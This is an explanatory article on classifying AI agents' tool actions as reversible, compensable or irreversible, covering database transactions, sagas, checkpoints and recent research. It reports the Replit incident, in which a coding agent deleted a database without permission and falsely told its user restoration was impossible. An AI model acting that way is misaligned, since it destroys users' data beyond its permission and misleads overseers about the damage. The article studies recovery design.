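# Classifying software agent actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible

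## Why stopping an agent does not undo its actions

Software agents built on language models edit files, move money, send messages and delete data. Classifying these actions by reversibility means sorting them by what someone could do about each one afterwards: restore the exact earlier state, take a further action that the affected people accept as equivalent, reduce the harm without making up for it, or do nothing. The problem is older than language models. Database engineers worked on it for decades because banks and airlines needed to know what would happen to a half-finished transfer or booking when a machine failed. It has come back because people now give agents long tasks with real consequences, and the obvious safeguard, a stop button, halts the agent without reversing what it has already done.

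### The agent, its context and the world

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a request to an outside program together with its arguments. For example, it might ask a payment service to refund 80 dollars on a particular order. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the request and returns the result, and the model then writes the next call. Anthropic's guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the parts of a harness as the loop, the tools, context management and guardrails. Because every call passes through the harness, it is the natural place to block, delay or log a call, or to ask a person about it.

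As the loop runs, both the context and the world state change. The context is the text the model receives at each step: its instructions, the conversation so far, its earlier calls and their results. The world state is everything outside the context that the agent's actions can change, such as files, account balances and other people's inboxes. The context is easy to cut back. Anthropic's programming interface keeps no memory of earlier turns, so the harness has to resend the history with each request, and leaving out the last ten messages in effect erases them. Leaving out those messages does not undo any changes the agent has made to the world state.

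The difference shows up in the rewind menu of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the menu always offers to restore the conversation to an earlier point, but it offers to restore the code only if the harness has recorded file changes since then. The harness records edits that the agent makes through the product's own editing tools, but not changes that shell commands make to files or the edits of most subagents (further agents that the main one starts). It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. For permanent history, Anthropic points users to version control systems such as Git. These limits apply even to files on a single machine, which are about the easiest part of the world state to restore.

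An agent's conversation history can also stop matching the effects of its actions. In Anthropic's developer kit, rewinding the files does not rewind the conversation, so the model continues with a record of edits that no longer exist. Rewinding the agent but not its actions is worse. *ACRFence (2026)* describes experiments in which a harness restored an agent to a point just before a payment it had already made, and the agent paid again.

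### Transaction, commit and rollback

Databases use transactions to deal with half-finished work. *Transactions*, a chapter in the PostgreSQL manual, gives the example of Alice paying Bob 100 dollars. The bank must subtract 100 from both Alice's balance and her branch's total, and add 100 to both Bob's balance and his branch's total. A transaction combines these four updates into one operation that happens completely or not at all. The program sends the command BEGIN, then the updates, then COMMIT. No other user of the database sees any of the changes until the commit. If the program finds partway through that Alice's balance has gone negative, it sends ROLLBACK, and the database cancels every update since BEGIN. A crash partway through has the same result.

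Once a transaction commits, the database guarantees that its changes will survive a crash, and ROLLBACK can no longer undo them. If Alice has paid the wrong person, Bob, the bank needs a second transfer to correct the mistake, and Bob may have withdrawn the money by then.

When a programmer sends PostgreSQL an update without BEGIN, the database wraps an implicit BEGIN and COMMIT around that single statement. Most agent tool calls behave the same way. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts an effect as committed once it is durable or visible from outside, where the agent's software can no longer automatically roll it back. An email, for example, commits when it leaves for the mail service. *Cordon* reports that current harnesses treat each tool call as an independent operation, check it, and run it directly on the underlying system. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues,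 2026) similarly reports that the programs coordinating agents' steps commonly treat a tool's effect as final when the tool returns. A task of twenty calls is therefore closer to twenty small transactions than to one large one, and each has committed before the next begins.

Suppose an agent makes Alice's 100-dollar payment with two tool calls, a debit and then a credit, and an operator stops it between them. If a database failed at that point in a transaction, it would reverse the debit when it recovered. The harness has no open transaction to cancel, so the debit remains and the credit is never made. This would not have happened if the agent had finished the task or never started it.

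*Agentic Transaction (2026)* defines a bounded run of agent steps that commits only if the task's conditions hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the intermediate effects. Chen and colleagues' prototype makes local changes on a shadow copy and keeps outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. On 45 workflows that they chose because each carried a risk, ordinary execution committed a policy-violating effect every time, and the prototype stopped all 45 before commit. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, which also holds back emails and transfers, let through all 500 valid messages in a test and blocked all 500 invalid ones. Both teams tested their own systems. Mohammadi and colleagues' system holds back only actions that a developer has labelled as irreversible, so a wrongly labelled email goes out at once.

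### What a halt leaves behind

Consider a shop whose order system has developed a fault, and an agent with the task of repairing it. The agent edits a configuration file that the shop keeps under version control. It refunds a customer 80 dollars, emails 400 customers, and deletes a storage volume, a virtual disk on which the order system has kept data. At this point a member of staff sees that something is wrong and halts the agent. There will be no fifth action, and that is the whole of what the halt achieves. The first four have left the following:

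- The configuration file has its new contents. The old contents are in the version history, but someone has to put them back, and the order system may have been running on the new settings in the meantime.
- The customer has the 80 dollars, or soon will, and the shop is 80 dollars short.
- Four hundred copies of the email sit in mailboxes that the shop does not control. Some customers will have read theirs, and a few may have acted on it.
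- The storage volume is gone. Whether the data are gone too depends on whether a copy exists somewhere else.

Practitioners have a rough rule that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation's own "four walls of control" are harder to undo. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a rewind feature for changes that agents make to files and databases, gives this rule in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*. The refund and the emails fit it, but the storage volume does not. It was entirely within the shop's control, yet its loss may turn out to be the worst of the four.

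The agent's context also survives the halt, and it is the only thing left behind that staff could erase in a second. Erasing it would be unwise because it records which calls the agent made and with what arguments. That record is more trustworthy than the model's own account of the damage. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database without permission and told the user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that restoring it was impossible. According to IT Brew, checkpoints did restore it, and a Replit spokesman attributed the agent's statement to hallucination.

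The list above assumes that the agent was halted between two calls. If it is halted during a call, it may be unclear whether the action took effect. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. Under its cancellation rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a cancellation may arrive after the server has finished the work, and the server may ignore it in that case or when it cannot cancel the request. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled, so it can discard the message that would have confirmed the effect. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same uncertainty without a halt, when a response times out after the change has already committed. Had the shop's staff stopped the agent during the mailing, they might not have known whether 400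 customers had the message, or 250, or none. Sending it again could have given some customers two copies.

### Three decisions that depend on the class

A gate is a check in the harness that lets a tool call through, refuses it or asks a person. Anthropic's guide calls reversibility "often a good criterion" for deciding whether an agent may act alone, and suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, such as calls to external services. CJ Combs, a consultant who spoke to IT Brew, did something similar for a scheduling agent that might set up a meeting with the wrong person. The system shows the user the proposed schedule and asks for confirmation. A gate that asked about every action would be safe but nearly useless, because an agent is meant to work without approval at each step. In the shop, the configuration edit could reasonably run without a question because one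 command restores the old version, but a person should read the email before it goes to 400 customers.

The harness, or whoever sets it up, also has to decide which state to save before an action changes it, a step called prior-state capture. The shop can copy the storage volume only before the agent deletes it. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends in IT Brew that agents leave critical operations to fixed scripts, which can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. Saving state takes time and storage, so it makes sense to know where it helps. A copy of the volume would bring the data back, but no saved copy would undo sending the emails.

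After an agent stops, staff still have to decide what to clean up. They need to know which effects they can reverse, which they can only make up for, and which of these options will expire soonest. Mohammadi and colleagues' system prepares for this by tagging each effect of a task it aborts as clean if a further action has cancelled it, leaked if it is irreversible and got out, or unresolved if something remains or the cancelling action failed.

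During clean-up, staff can check the payment record and the mail log. Decisions about whether to gate an action and what to save rest only on predictions, and an error in either may be impossible to correct by the time anyone discovers it. If a harness wrongly classifies the volume as recoverable, for example, it will skip the copy, and nobody will notice until someone needs the data.

### How much agent research includes rollback

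Researchers have studied what agents remember far more than how to reverse what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on persistent agents, which carry memories, permissions or open commitments from one task to the next. Of the 435 works it covers, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. A rollback mechanism of any kind appears in 27, about 6 per cent, and none of the works reports how often recovery succeeds after something goes wrong or what resources it requires.

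The count of 27 is a rough figure. The survey covered research works, not products in use, and its 435 works include benchmarks, other surveys and some older papers on human memory, which would not be expected to have a rollback mechanism. The share among works that build agents is therefore probably higher than 6 per cent. When a second person coded 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, the two agreed on rollback for only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked, so Ding and colleagues treat 27 as an estimate that could be off by several works. However, they deliberately searched for neglected topics, including rollback, so their collection should contain more work on it than a neutral sample would. They also found that the share rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5 per cent in 2026.

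The most important point for the shop is that the count of 27 combines three different abilities. A system may revert a stored fact in the agent's own memory. It may compensate for a workflow that stopped halfway, often using sagas, which are chains of small database transactions that each come with a compensating action. Or it may undo a completed effect outside the system, such as a payment or a deletion. Reverting the agent's memory would not reverse the refund, unsend the emails or restore the missing volume. Ding and colleagues do not count the three abilities separately, but they judge that the ability to undo outside effects is rarer than the total suggests.

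## Four classes of action and the tests that separate them

Jim Gray, a database researcher who worked on fault-tolerant systems at Tandem Computers, needed to know what a database should do with each action inside a transaction when the transaction fails. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), he divided actions into three kinds:

- An unprotected action is one that the system need not undo, such as writing to a temporary file.
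- A protected action is one that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails, such as an ordinary database update.
- A real action is one that nobody can undo. His examples include operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings, and also the commit itself.

The kind determines how the database handles the action. For a protected action, it logs the old and new values so that it can later undo the action by working backwards through the log. Unprotected actions and reads need no record. The database can't use the log to undo a real action, so it records the intention and carries out the action only when the transaction commits.

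Gray's three kinds of action (unprotected, protected and real) are defined by how a database should handle them, so they are a poor guide to how much anyone could repair. Overwriting a temporary file destroys the old contents, but the action is unprotected because nobody needs them back. A later action may be able to make up for a real one. Gray's example is a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel. Each booking is a finished transaction at another company, so the travel agent can only cancel it, not roll it back. Gray therefore added a fourth kind, a transaction nested inside a larger one, which a compensating transaction can reverse after outsiders have seen its effects. Most tool calls made by software agents commit as soon as they run, so few of them are protected in Gray's sense. For software agents, the distinctions that matter are among actions that have already taken effect.

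### A test for each boundary

Let *s* be the world state before an action and *a*(*s*) the state after it. An action belongs to the first class below whose test it passes.

If *a*(*s*) = *s*, the action changed nothing and there is nothing to undo. Reads are the main case, such as opening a file or querying a database. Almost every call changes something, if only by adding a line to an access log, so someone has to decide which changes count. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose reversibility labels for agents' tools and, for this class, require no change "within the declared effect boundary". They warn that a database command beginning with SELECT, the usual keyword for a read, might do more than read, because it can call functions.

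An action *a* has a simple undo if some available action *u* restores the prior state *s*, so that *u*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*. A program can check this by comparing the two states. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a simple undo. Someone must have recorded the whole prior state. The principal, meaning the person or account whose recovery options are under assessment, must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log might contain every old value without giving the agent the right to restore them. An action also fails the test if undoing it leaves even a small residue. For example, in the database system SQLite, creating a table that numbers its rows automatically and then dropping it leaves an empty internal table behind.

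Compensation depends on human judgement. A compensating action leads to a state that differs from *s* but that the affected parties accept as equivalent, at a maximum cost known in advance. Cancelling a hotel room for a fixed fee passes this test, even though the fee has been paid and the hotel's records still show a cancelled booking. If the hotel hasn't said what it will charge, the cancellation fails the test because its cost has no known limit.

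Partial mitigation improves the situation without reaching a state that the affected parties would accept as equivalent. The test is whether the further action results in less harm than there would be without it. For example, changing a leaked password prevents new misuse but does not recover anything an intruder has already copied.

An action is irreversible if no available action can remove, compensate or reduce its effect. This is the hardest class to establish because it requires showing that no such action exists. Someone who looks for an undo and finds none may have looked in the wrong place. The Replit agent made this mistake when it told its user that a deleted database could not be recovered.

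### Classifying the shop's four actions

The agent will have read some log files to find the fault in the shop's order system, and those reads need no undoing. The configuration edit has a simple undo for the file itself, because staff can restore the old version. But if the new settings led the order system to charge some customers the wrong postage, restoring the file does not correct those charges. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its worst effect, counting consequences as well as the change to the file or record. By that rule, the edit has a simple undo only if the new settings had no further consequences while they were in force.

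Suppose the agent sent the 80-dollar refund to the wrong customer. The shop cannot take the money back on its own, but it can ask the customer to return it. If the customer agrees, both end up with the right amount, along with some extra entries in their accounts and perhaps a card fee, so the refund is compensable. If the customer refuses, the shop may have to write off the loss. Gray's example of a compensating transaction is correcting an underpayment, which the payer can do alone by sending more. Correcting an overpayment is harder because the person who gained from it has to cooperate.

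Suppose the email wrongly told 400 customers that the shop had cancelled their orders. The shop can send a correction, which will satisfy many of them. But a customer who has already bought the goods elsewhere will not consider the correction as good as never having received the first email. The shop can therefore only partly mitigate the harm.

If the shop has an up-to-date copy of the deleted storage volume, it can restore the data exactly. If the copy is a day old, a day's orders will be missing. Without a copy, staff might still rebuild some orders from payment records and confirmation emails, which is partial mitigation. Only data that staff cannot rebuild from any source are irreversibly lost. Under this strict definition, fewer actions are irreversible than people usually suppose.

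### Three current schemes

Researchers have recently proposed several ways to classify agents' actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts them into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible, so that an agent can tell which steps to reverse when a user changes their mind while it is working. Waghmare and Sufi define five levels, R0 to R4, to be declared for each tool before an agent uses it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, lists twelve classes of action so that a bank can state which ones a particular agent may and may not take. The table below matches these schemes to the tests above.

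| What a further action can achieve | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | Idempotent, e.g. read a file | R0, no effect | Read or retrieve; analyse or compute |
| Exact prior state | Reversible, e.g. create a file, set a flag | R1, restorable | Draft for a person; recommend or route; write internal records |
| Accepted equivalent at bounded cost | Compensable, e.g. send an email, book a ticket | R2, compensable | Submit or commit internally ("semi-reversible"); bounded transactions ("partially reversible") |
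| Less harm only | No class | No exact match; R3, hard to recover, is nearest | External communication ("hard to reverse") |
| Nothing | Irreversible, e.g. a settled payment; also covers prohibitive cost | R4, irreversible; includes intended disclosure to outsiders | Move funds; regulatory filing; access and infrastructure change |
| Not a degree of reversibility | None | None | Delegate or spawn ("amplifying") |

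The position of Hsu and colleagues' middle classes is approximate because their list gives labels such as "semi-reversible" without a test for applying them.

The schemes differ most on email. Zhai and colleagues use it as an example of a compensable action, with a correction as the compensation. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The schemes differ partly on whose acceptance counts. For Zhai and colleagues, a compensation works if the result suits the user's new instructions. In one of their test cases, a user changes an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal, and a second message satisfies the new instructions. Waghmare and Sufi are concerned that nobody can make a recipient forget information. If the email had contained a list of customers' addresses, a correction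 would have achieved almost nothing. The shop's false cancellation notice falls between these cases, and neither scheme has a class that fits it.

Many actions also send notices as a side effect, as refunds often do. Waghmare and Sufi grade these actions by their main change and disregard the notice. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notice might choose a higher class.

Hsu and colleagues say they organise their twelve classes by reversibility, but the last classes on the list follow risk instead. They label changes to permissions and deployments to production "irreversible and risk-amplifying", although an administrator can often change a permission back. They label creating another agent "amplifying", which is not a degree of reversibility. The list has no class for deleting data, so the shop's lost volume fits best under infrastructure change. These labels may help a bank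 decide which actions to prohibit, but staff who used them to plan a clean-up could give up on a permission change that would take a minute to reverse.

### Idempotent does not mean unchanged

Zhai and colleagues define idempotent actions in words as actions that do not modify the world state, but their formula does not match this definition. The formula, *a*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*s*), means that doing the action twice has the same result as doing it once, which is the usual meaning of idempotence. Every read satisfies it, but so do many actions that change a great deal. Deleting the shop's storage volume may have been the most damaging action, yet the formula puts it in the same class as reading a file because a second deletion would change nothing.

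Idempotence helps when a call times out and it is unclear whether the action took effect, because the harness can repeat an idempotent call without further damage.

The idempotence formula, *a*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*s*), also conflicts with the definition of a reversible action, which requires an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that *a*⁻¹(*a*(*s*)) = *s*. If an action satisfies both formulas in every state, applying the inverse to both sides of the first gives *a*(*s*) = *s*, so the action changes nothing. But setting a flag, which Zhai and colleagues give as an example of a reversible action, satisfies the idempotence formula and changes the flag.

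Setting a flag has no fixed inverse, because unsetting it restores the prior state only if the flag was unset to begin with. Similarly, deleting a file reverses its creation only if the agent did not overwrite an older file of the same name. To reverse such actions reliably, someone has to know the prior state. The test for a simple undo therefore has to consider the state in which the agent acted, not just the tool's name.

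This slip does not affect Zhai and colleagues' experiments, where the tools they label idempotent are searches and look-ups. It would matter if someone used the formula to label real tools, because the paper's procedure for reversing steps skips idempotent actions. The procedure would skip the volume's deletion as if the agent had only read the volume.

### Completeness and cost are separate scales

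Waghmare and Sufi define R3, "hard to recover", as recovery that needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. It also includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state. R1 depends mainly on how much of the prior state can be restored, while R3 depends on who has to do the work and how much it takes. Suppose the shop's cloud provider keeps deleted volumes for a week and its support staff will restore one on request. The shop would get all its data back, but the deletion would still be R3 because recovery needs a human. By contrast, the agent could send a correction to the email in a second, but that would repair only part of the harm.

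Recovery varies on two scales, completeness and burden. Completeness ranges from restoring the exact prior state, to providing an accepted equivalent, to reducing the harm, to recovering nothing. Burden includes money, time and whether the principal can act without help. Complete and partial recoveries can each be easy or burdensome. Waghmare and Sufi partly acknowledge mixing the scales, listing among their limitations that R3 combines recovery requiring a human with a blanket treatment of access and availability effects. Zhai and colleagues also mix them, since their irreversible class includes actions whose compensation exists but costs too much. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines the scales in a single score, which falls for a compensable action according to a weight for losses such as a cancellation fee.

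A single scale is convenient for a gate, which only has to decide whether to let a call through. R3 makes sense there because a person should probably approve an action first if the agent could not repair its own mistake. Deciding what to save beforehand requires both scales. If support staff can restore the volume in full, the shop may not need another copy, but it should know how long the restoration would take.

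### What the irreversibility cost principle proves

Zhai and colleagues use their classes to derive what they call the Irreversibility Cost Principle. A user revises a task while the agent is working, and some of the steps the agent has already taken conflict with the new instructions. The principle gives the cost of each conflicting step:

- An idempotent step costs nothing, because there is nothing to undo.
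- A reversible step costs whatever its inverse costs, which is typically little.
- A compensable step has a compensation cost greater than zero, which no algorithm can avoid once the agent has taken the step.
- An irreversible step makes it impossible to satisfy the revised instructions in full.

They summarise this as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". According to the proof, each case follows directly from the definitions, so the principle restates those definitions and adds no independent finding about agents.

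The definitions do not fully support the proof, either. According to the proof, compensation has a nonzero cost "by definition", but the definition of a compensable action does not mention cost. It is reasonable to assume that any further action costs at least one tool call, but then an exact undo has a cost too, and the definitions do not make compensation the more expensive of the two. Restoring a large database exactly from a backup could take all night, while cancelling a restaurant booking takes a minute. The claim of impossibility has a similar gap, because the irreversible class includes actions that could in principle be fully corrected but whose compensation is prohibitively expensive.

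A better planner cannot unsend an email, but it can choose when to send it. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of reversing work to the available actions rather than the algorithm, though one remedy they suggest is to restructure the work so that irreversible steps come later. In their scripted simulations, a revision that arrived before any compensable or irreversible step left nothing difficult to reverse. Their principle describes the difficulty that remains after the agent has acted, which depends partly on the order in which it chose to act.

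Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. If the shop's agent has five tools, for reading files, editing files, making refunds, sending emails and deleting volumes, two of them qualify and the ratio is 0.4. They claim that a run of *n* actions with ratio *ρ* is expected to include at least (1 − *ρ*) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs. For twenty calls by the shop's agent, that would be at least twelve.

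This does not follow, because the ratio counts tools and the claim is about calls. The agent might read sixteen files, edit one, and make one refund, one mailing and one deletion. Only three of its twenty calls would have unavoidable costs, and even those would matter only if they conflicted with the user's revision. In one of Zhai and colleagues' own runs, the ratio was 0.25 and the agent had taken nine actions when the revision arrived. The formula predicts that at least 6.75 of them had unavoidable costs, but only one needed compensation.

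Zhai and colleagues also tested whether a lower ratio makes a task harder to revise. Agents running on the DeepSeek-V3 model planned events, arranged travel and published reports using simulated tools that the researchers had already classified. A second instance of the model scored the results from 1 to 5. Their method reverses the earliest conflicting step and everything after it, but keeps the work before it. Its score fell from 3.70 at a ratio of 1.0 to 2.92 at a ratio of 0.25. A comparison agent that knew about the revision from the start, and so had nothing to undo, also did worse, falling from 3.89 to 3.36. This suggests that about two thirds of the decline in the method's score came from something other than the need to undo work. The tasks with more compensable and irreversible tools may have been harder in other ways.

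The gap between the method and the comparison agent is a better measure of how hard undoing is. It was 0.19 at a ratio of 1.0, 0.77 at 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. The gap widened once some tools were compensable or irreversible, then narrowed as their share grew. Zhai and colleagues' text gives a gap of 0.87 for the lowest ratio, which does not match the scores in their table. The results support the claim that revisions are easiest to absorb when every step has an exact undo, but they do not show that the ratio predicts task difficulty below 1.0.

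### Reversibility is different from severity

A reversible action can still do serious harm. If an agent removes a hospital's access to patient records for an hour, an administrator can restore every permission exactly, but during that hour a doctor may have given a patient a drug without seeing a note about an allergy. Conversely, deleting a temporary file that has no copy is irreversible but does not matter to anyone. Gray's unprotected actions include cases like this, which a database can ignore because nobody would want them reversed.

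If the class has to cover every consequence of an action, as it does for Waghmare and Sufi, then the patient's injury means that removing access was not reversible. But the more consequences the class covers, the more reversibility becomes a measure of harm, and the fewer actions have an exact undo. It is more informative to say that the permissions are restorable and to assess separately what could happen while they are missing. Waghmare and Sufi partly do this, since they warn that a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and they do not offer their levels as a replacement for assessing severity. However, they place changes to access in R3 as a category, even those an administrator could easily reverse, which brings some of the severity back into the class.

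Other schemes use reversibility as one input to severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the consequences of agents' actions by reversibility, scope (whether the effect reaches anyone beyond the current user) and privilege (whether the action gives another party lasting access or new capabilities). An action counts as reversible if the environment offers an operation to restore the prior state. Because this is a yes-or-no value with no place for compensation, the refund and the lost volume would get the same value. The scale's highest level is for sequences in which each consequential action is more severe than the one before, such as copying data to an outsider and then deleting the original.

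Hsu and colleagues record reversibility separately from customer and market impact when they describe a whole agent, but not when they classify its actions. Transfers of one dollar and a million dollars are both classed as "move funds" and labelled irreversible, although a bank would care far more about a mistake in the second. If the need for approval depended only on whether an exact undo existed, a person would have to review every deletion of a temporary file, while the agent could lock the hospital out of its records without review.

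## How compensating actions work and fail

If Gray's travel agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a car, someone has to cancel the two bookings. In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a general procedure for such cases, called a saga. It splits a long piece of work into a chain of small transactions and pairs each one with a compensating transaction. The alternative, one large transaction that stays open for hours, can slow down everyone else who needs the same data.

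### What a saga guarantees

Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, give a formal account of the model. Call the steps T1 to Tn and their compensations C1 to Cn. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, without waiting for the rest. If all the steps commit, so does the saga. If the saga aborts after step k, the full sequence is:

T1, T2, …, Tk, Ck, …, C2, C1

In a saga, either every step takes effect, or the system compensates for each completed step, starting with the most recent. In Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's version, the last step has no compensating action, because once it commits, the whole saga has committed.

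Running compensating actions in reverse order protects steps that depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent opens an account for a new customer and then places an order on it. Cancelling the order and then closing the account should work, but if the agent tries to close the account first, the shop's system may refuse because an order is still open.

This guarantee is weaker than a database transaction's. Other people can see the effects of each step before the saga ends, and according to arc42's *saga pattern*, a compensation does not undo what they have already seen. A hotel might turn a guest away because of a booking that a saga cancels a minute later. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* suggests marking such a record as in progress to signal to other programs that it may still change.

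Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's definition also requires that, if a saga aborts, the compensation for every completed step commits. This is an axiom of the model, so whoever builds a saga has to make it true. The owner of a database can usually do so by rerunning the compensation until it succeeds. An agent that books through a hotel's website cannot guarantee that the hotel will accept a cancellation.

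### Ordering the steps around the point of no return

Some steps cannot be compensated. *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) proposed a model for work that spans several databases, in which each part is either compensatable or retriable. The system can repeat a retriable step until it succeeds. Later accounts add a pivot, which Microsoft describes as the saga's point of no return. Once the pivot succeeds, the system no longer compensates and must complete all remaining steps. The pivot is often an irreversible step, but it can also be the last compensatable step or the first retriable one.

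The resulting rule puts compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then retriable steps. If any step up to and including the pivot fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order. If a later step fails, the system retries it until it succeeds. A step that is neither compensatable nor retriable can only be the pivot, so a saga can have only one such step. With two, the second may fail after the first has committed, and no ordering can preserve the guarantee.

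Suppose an agent is arranging a trip. Cancelling the hotel costs 20, a hiking permit costs 150 and is non-refundable, and the flight booking fails one time in ten. If only the flight can fail, the expected loss depends on the order of the bookings:

| Order of booking | Loss if the flight fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, permit, flight | 170 | 17 |
| Hotel, flight, permit | 20 | 2 |
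| Flight, hotel, permit | 0 | 0 |

Moving the permit to the end reduces the expected loss from 17 to 2 without changing any tool or price. Booking the flight first reduces it to zero, but only because no other step in the example can fail. If the hotel booking also fails one time in twenty and the flight costs 60 to cancel, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.70 when the flight is booked before the hotel and 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.90 when the hotel is booked first.

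More generally, suppose a step costs *c* to cancel and fails with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. Comparing two neighbouring steps in both orders shows that the one with the lower value of *c*(1 − *p*)/*p* should go first, so the agent should start with steps that are cheap to cancel and likely to fail. The value is 380 for the hotel and 540 for the flight. The permit's would be 2,850 even if it failed as often as the hotel, so it goes last.

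A saga's designer knows the steps in advance, but an agent often chooses its next step only after seeing the result of the last one, so it can't sort all its steps beforehand. It can still follow a cruder version of the rule by checking, before any call that has no compensation, whether any step that might fail remains. Mohammadi and colleagues' system applies a similar idea when it holds back emails and transfers.

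### How a compensation goes wrong

The expected loss of 2 in the example assumes that the hotel always accepts the cancellation. If one cancellation in five fails and the traveller has to pay 200 for the unused room, the expected loss rises to 5.60. Microsoft warns that compensating transactions can fail and leave the system in an inconsistent state. A harness can retry a compensation after a brief network fault, but if the hotel refuses the cancellation, a person has to take over.

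A compensation also needs information. To cancel a flight, the agent must supply the confirmation reference the airline returned at booking. If the harness didn't save that reference, the agent can't use the cancellation tool. Logging every call and its result solves this problem for bookings, but not always for changes that overwrite data. When an agent sets a product's price to 30, the call contains the new price, and the log contains the old one only if the tool returned it or the harness read it beforehand.

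Running a compensation twice can create a new error. Suppose the harness sends a customer 80 dollars to make up for an overcharge, the connection drops, and the harness sends the money again. Cancelling a particular booking is safer to repeat, because the booking is already cancelled when the second request arrives. The usual protection for payments is an idempotency key, a unique label the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeats. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that these keys can expire. If staff resume a clean-up after the key has expired, the service may treat the repeated payment as a new one.

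Zhu and colleagues also stress that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions. A company might let an agent make bookings but not cancel them. An agent can also lose permission during a task, and some services check permission when they accept a request while others check when they carry it out. If staff revoke a misbehaving agent's credentials, it can no longer run compensations, so someone else needs the authority to run them.

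### Compensating after a timeout

Suppose an agent tries to book a hotel room and the request times out. The agent can't tell whether the booking went through, and retrying could book a second room. Sending a cancellation can also go wrong, because the hotel may reply that no such booking exists and then finish processing the original request, leaving a booking that everyone believes was cancelled.

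Checking the booking list may not show whether the original request succeeded. According to Zhu and colleagues, a query can correctly report that there is no booking while an earlier request is still on its way, and some services take time to show changes they have already made. The agent needs to know the latest time at which the original request could take effect and how long a change takes to appear. Once both periods have passed, an empty list shows that the booking doesn't exist. If the hotel doesn't provide this information, the outcome may stay unknown. The cancellation can also time out, which creates the same problem.

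Zhu and colleagues built a controller for this situation. It lists every state that fits the evidence so far and blocks any action that could cause a new violation, such as a duplicate booking, in any of them. A planner then recommends whether to wait, query, retry, compensate or continue with other work. The researchers tested two language models on 58 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same evidence and controller, but the model received the planner's advice in only one. The models reached a certified completion in 30 runs with advice and 9 without. A completion was certified if the available evidence established that the task was done. The models also proposed fewer actions with advice, 272 compared with 399.

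The researchers gave the planner a list of the possible commit times and later outcomes, and few real services publish anything like that. The experiment doesn't establish that planning several steps ahead is necessary. On a separate set of 37 cases without language models, three other methods of choosing the next action each completed 28, the same number as the planner. Advice from a simple rule might have helped the models just as much, but Zhu and colleagues say that testing this requires a separate comparison. Even with the planner's advice, 28 of the 58 runs ended without a certified completion.

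### Why restoring a checkpoint can repeat an action

An agent can also repeat an action on an outside system after a harness restores the agent to an earlier checkpoint, because the checkpoint usually covers only the agent's context, not the state of the world. In the *ACRFence* experiments, the agent paid twice this way.

Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint, the agent pays a supplier 500, and the harness then crashes. When the harness restores the checkpoint, the context contains the instruction to pay the supplier but no record of the payment, so the model writes a payment call again. If it also writes a new reference number, nothing in the request identifies it to the supplier's bank as a repeat.

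Restarting an agent from an old checkpoint is safe only if the harness has compensated for the actions taken since that checkpoint or tells the agent about them. The harness must keep its record of those actions outside the checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint will erase it. The harness can then compare each new call with the record before running it.

### Finding the compensating call

In a traditional saga, a programmer writes each compensation by hand, but an agent may combine tools in ways that no programmer planned. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga model to groups of agents working on a shared plan. Its system pairs each operation with a compensating one and records the operation's inputs, outputs and status, along with what its compensation requires. It also keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations, which it uses after a failure to decide what to compensate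 and in what order. If a flight booking fails, for example, it cancels the related hotel and train.

Chang and Geng describe the result of a failure as a "coherently compensated return to the original state". Sagas don't guarantee this, because compensation can leave effects such as a cancellation fee.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, put recovery in the harness. Their extension, RAC, writes each tool call to a persistent log before running it and adds the result afterwards. If a call fails, RAC goes through three stages:

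1. It retries the call, waiting between attempts, if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job and tries that.
3. It compensates for every completed step, so that dependent steps come before the steps they depend on.

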